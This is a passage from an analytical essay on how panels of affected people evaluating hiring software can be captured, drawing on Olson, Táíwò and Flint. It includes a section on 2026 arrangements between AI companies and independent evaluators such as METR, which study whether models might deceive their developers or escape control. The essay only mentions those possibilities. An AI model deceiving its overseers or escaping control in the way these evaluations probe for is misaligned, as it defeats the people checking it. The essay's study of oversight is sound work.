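The process could still be captured without the developer, because the word "community" can hide differences in power, as Birhane and colleagues point out. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake tend to out-organise large groups whose members each have little at stake, even when the large group has more to gain in total.

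Suppose a panel is considering a rule that ranking tools must ignore gaps in people's work records. Three software companies would each lose $60,000 a year. Four thousand applicants would gain an average of $100 each, or $400,000 in total. Sending someone to argue at every meeting costs $5,000. Each company would pay that to avoid a loss twelve times as large, but no applicant would pay it to gain $100. The applicants could share the cost at $1.25 each, but each gets the same rule whether or not she pays, so she has a reason to leave it to the others.

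Olson thought that large groups mostly organise when members get something that non-members don't, such as insurance through a union, and that their political influence is a by-product. The carers' group is an example. People join it for company and advice, and it can speak about hiring software only because it already exists. Applicants with poor spelling have no such group because they never had a reason to meet. An evaluator who recruits through existing organisations will therefore hear from the carers, and may end up with a rule that helps them at the expense of people who have no group.

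The theory predicts less action than we sometimes see. The Shipt workers pooled their pay records although each could have waited for others to do it. But sharing a pay record takes a few minutes, and Olson's argument is weakest where taking part takes little effort. Paying people to attend also gives them the kind of private benefit Olson describes. If the panel covers an applicant's wages and childcare, she no longer has to weigh those expenses against her $100 stake.

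### Who gets into the room

A group that does organise still has to send a representative. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, recalls a phone call in which a journalist offered to hand a story over to him because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor whose parents had entered the United States as skilled workers. Neither he nor the journalist had lived in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. Táíwò observes that if he had grown up in one, the call probably wouldn't have happened.

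The argument generalises in four steps:

1. Schools, immigration laws, prisons and employers filter who reaches the places where people make decisions.
2. The members of a disadvantaged group who get through therefore differ systematically from those who don't, often in the very respects under discussion.
3. People in those places who want to respect the disadvantaged tend to defer to whichever members of the group are present.
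4. Those members' interests don't always match the interests of everyone else in the group.

So deference can hand control of a group's agenda and resources to its most advantaged members. Táíwò calls this "elite capture", and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the carers' group sends its chair, a solicitor who took three years off to look after her mother. She asks that the tool give credit for professional qualifications kept up during a break. That would help her but not members who cleaned offices before their break, and it may push them further down the list.

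Defenders of standpoint theory can reply that this argument applies only to deference. A standpoint requires shared reflection, so choosing a spokesperson by her social category does not follow from the theory. Táíwò largely agrees. He accepts the theory's basic claims and concedes that the person deferred to may well know more than anyone else present. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), the introduction to an interview, presents deference as a betrayal of the theory's spirit.

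He is more pessimistic about what suffering teaches. He accepts that humiliation can build understanding, particularly when people reflect on it together, but he would bet that it destroys more often than it builds, and writes that "oppression is not a prep school". A defender could answer that the theory requires only some people to have done this reflecting. That is a good philosophical answer, but the evaluator can't see who has done it. She will look for signs such as fluency, confidence and a title, which are more common among the advantaged. Still, not everything an advantaged spokesperson says is suspect. The solicitor and the cleaners have the same interest in seeing why the tool rejected them. The evaluator can consult other members only about the proposals that would help the spokesperson more than the people she speaks for.

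Táíwò proposes building new "rooms" instead, and his example is Flint, Michigan, where officials switched the city's water supply to a river in 2014. Within a month, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling water. The state's environmental department, which had fifty trained scientists, said the water was safe, and later produced a report that kept the lead figures within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited their own scientists, handed out sample kits to neighbours and showed that the report was wrong. Having an African-American emergency manager oversee the switch had not helped the residents, many of whom were also African-American.

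Flint is a favourable case for residents and experts working together because a laboratory can measure lead, whereas Amsterdam's council could not have used a laboratory to determine whether processing everyone's data was disproportionate. But Flint's residents also wanted the lead out of the water, which a deferential official would have missed by asking them how the situation felt.

### People who pose as the harmed

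A company that sells a rival ranking tool could fund a group called Applicants for Fair Hiring and have it propose a rule that only the company's product meets. Campaigners with better motives can do something similar, for instance by bringing in people who oppose all hiring software and have never applied for a warehouse job.

An evaluator can ask participants who pays them and whether they can show a rejection email. But such checks also turn away people who were harmed without getting any record of it, like the tenant whose landlord never mentioned her score. It makes sense to check hardest where deception would do the most damage. If the group submits 500 identical forms to a public consultation, the forms could decide a vote, but they add only one proposal to a list of criteria. The other participants can then discuss whether the proposal is a good one. It might be, since a rival may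 have found a real defect because it had a reason to look. Invented testimony is more dangerous. If someone falsely says that the tool rejected her for having an Irish surname, the evaluator may spend weeks testing for that, so the evaluator should look for a record or a second case before relying on the claim.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Several safeguards would make capture harder, though some of them help one would-be captor while hindering another.

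Independent funding means that neither the developer nor a rival pays the panel. A regulator could charge every company that sells hiring software a fee and use the money to pay participants the same amount whatever they conclude. The developer would no longer control who is invited back, but whoever runs the fund would gain some of that power. Paying participants nothing would be simpler but worse, because only people who could afford to attend would come.

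If participants control the agenda, the organiser can't stop them from discussing whether to use the tool at all. But they may need extra meetings to agree on an agenda, and they may choose questions for which the evaluator has no data. The most confident members will also have the most say over the agenda, so this arrangement frees the panel from the chain's control but leaves it more exposed to the solicitor's. An evaluator can reduce that risk by asking each member privately for topics before the first meeting.

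Requiring written answers takes little work. Those in the chain would have to respond to each recommendation within, say, two months, giving reasons for any refusal and quoting the panel's own wording so that readers can see whether translation has changed the meaning. Companies can still answer with boilerplate, and probably will if a panel makes 80 recommendations, so the panel would do better to make ten.

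Publishing dissent shows readers when a summary has played down a disagreement, whether the chain or the panel's chair wrote it. If nine of twelve members accept the tool and three object, readers can weigh the three objections. But the chain can also quote whichever side suits it. Dissenters also need to be able to stay anonymous, because a rejected applicant who is still looking for work may not want employers to find her name under an attack on one of them.

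Rotation stops members from becoming the chain's trusted regulars or the group's permanent spokespeople. But if a panel of twelve replaces its six longest-serving members every year, nobody starts a year with more than one year's experience, while the chain's lawyer may have attended for ten. Rotation thus reduces the risk of capture through long-serving members but can give the organiser more influence. To offset this, former members could stay on as paid advisers without a vote.

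Whether a panel can recommend stopping a project is a test of whether it is free to say what the organiser least wants to hear. The recommendation need not be binding. Amsterdam's Participation Council had this power and used it, but the city ran its pilot anyway and no longer has the council. A company that knows a panel might recommend stopping a product may also submit only its least controversial ones, and a captured panel could use the same power to damage a rival. Someone senior enough to stop the project should at least have to publish an answer to the recommendation.

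### How evaluators and AI companies wrote their terms in 2026

Contracts now address some of these problems, but for independent evaluators rather than affected parties. In October 2026 Anthropic gave researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal information, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. These evaluators study questions such as whether a model might deceive its developers. Anyone might be harmed if a powerful model escaped control, but nobody chose METR's staff because an AI system had harmed them.

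Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Сизов (2026) reports the company's terms with METR in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's terms differ between evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes those for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

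| Agreement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture; no veto over publication | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Results on models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can also request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
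| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Information from conversations with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently; OpenAI can also request redaction of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

The right-hand column is the part most worth copying. A company may have good reasons to keep something secret, and readers can allow for that if they know roughly what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential to the arrangement.

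It has limits, as an exchange in the British Parliament showed. In November, METR published a redacted report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. When a committee of MPs asked for the full text, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title that commercial sensitivity was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. Sending the full report to a trusted body is a reasonable compromise. Transluce's agreement includes a version of this, but the body is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

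OpenAI also kept much control over who evaluates and what they look at. It must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR can set its own priorities for one of its assessments, but only within a single training run. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months earlier the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

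Some of these terms would suit a panel of carers badly. Delaying publication so that a problem can be fixed makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it makes little sense for a finding that rejected applicants can't get an explanation, since publishing that endangers nobody. A rule like the one on employee conversations would let the chain suppress what a recruiter had admitted to the panel, unless someone could prove it another way. Affected parties also have private information, such as a mother's illness or a night in a cell, so a panel's contract should let both participants and the company redact. OpenAI's protocols for its evaluators, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A panel could borrow those directly, for example by barring the chain for a year from hiring a member as a consultant.

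These terms all cover what evaluators can see and say. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### Are affected parties easier to capture?

The risk of capture is a reason to prefer other evaluators to affected parties only if those evaluators are safer from it. A developer already controls its own evaluation. Regulators can fail too, as they did in the Flint water crisis, although that failure looks more like officials protecting themselves than an outside interest controlling them.

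Experts depend on the industry in ways that rejected applicants don't. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might well have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take back. But METR has since published at least one finding unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That conclusion was published even though Anthropic could redact any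 non-public information from the review.

Applicants have no career in AI to protect, and few will ever socialise with developers. But they can't easily check a technical claim such as the nine days, they may need a job or a benefit from the organisation they are judging, and most will do this only once, against people who do it for a living. Overall, they are probably easier for an organiser to influence than METR is, but harder to keep supportive for long.

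A company also has more to gain from capturing these evaluations, because readers discount its praise for its own product but may take the approval of people it rejected at face value. Arnstein, whom Birhane and colleagues quote, complained that participation without power lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered".

How much readers should discount a panel's verdict depends on whether the panel approved or rejected the tool. Suppose there are 100 good ranking tools and 100 bad ones, and an honest panel approves 80 of the good ones and 20 of the bad. Suppose also that developers have captured a random half of the panels, and that captured panels approve everything.

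| | Good tools approved | Bad tools approved | Good tools rejected | Bad tools rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All panels honest | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Half captured by developers | 90 | 60 | 10 | 40 |

Capture by developers lowers the chance that an approved tool is good from 80% to 60%. A rejected tool is still bad 80% of the time, because panels that developers control never reject anything, so every rejection comes from a panel they don't control. If rivals or campaigners had captured the panels instead, approvals would be as reliable as before and rejections would be less reliable. The same reasoning applies to METR's finding about the warning threshold and to the advice to stop from Amsterdam's council, which can't have resulted from the city's influence.

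A reader who suspects that the supermarket chain ran the panel can therefore ignore the panel's endorsement and still take its complaints seriously. Either kind of capture damages criteria less than verdicts, because people can examine the reasons for a criterion without trusting whoever proposed it. But they can't do this if the organiser has deleted the criterion from the minutes.
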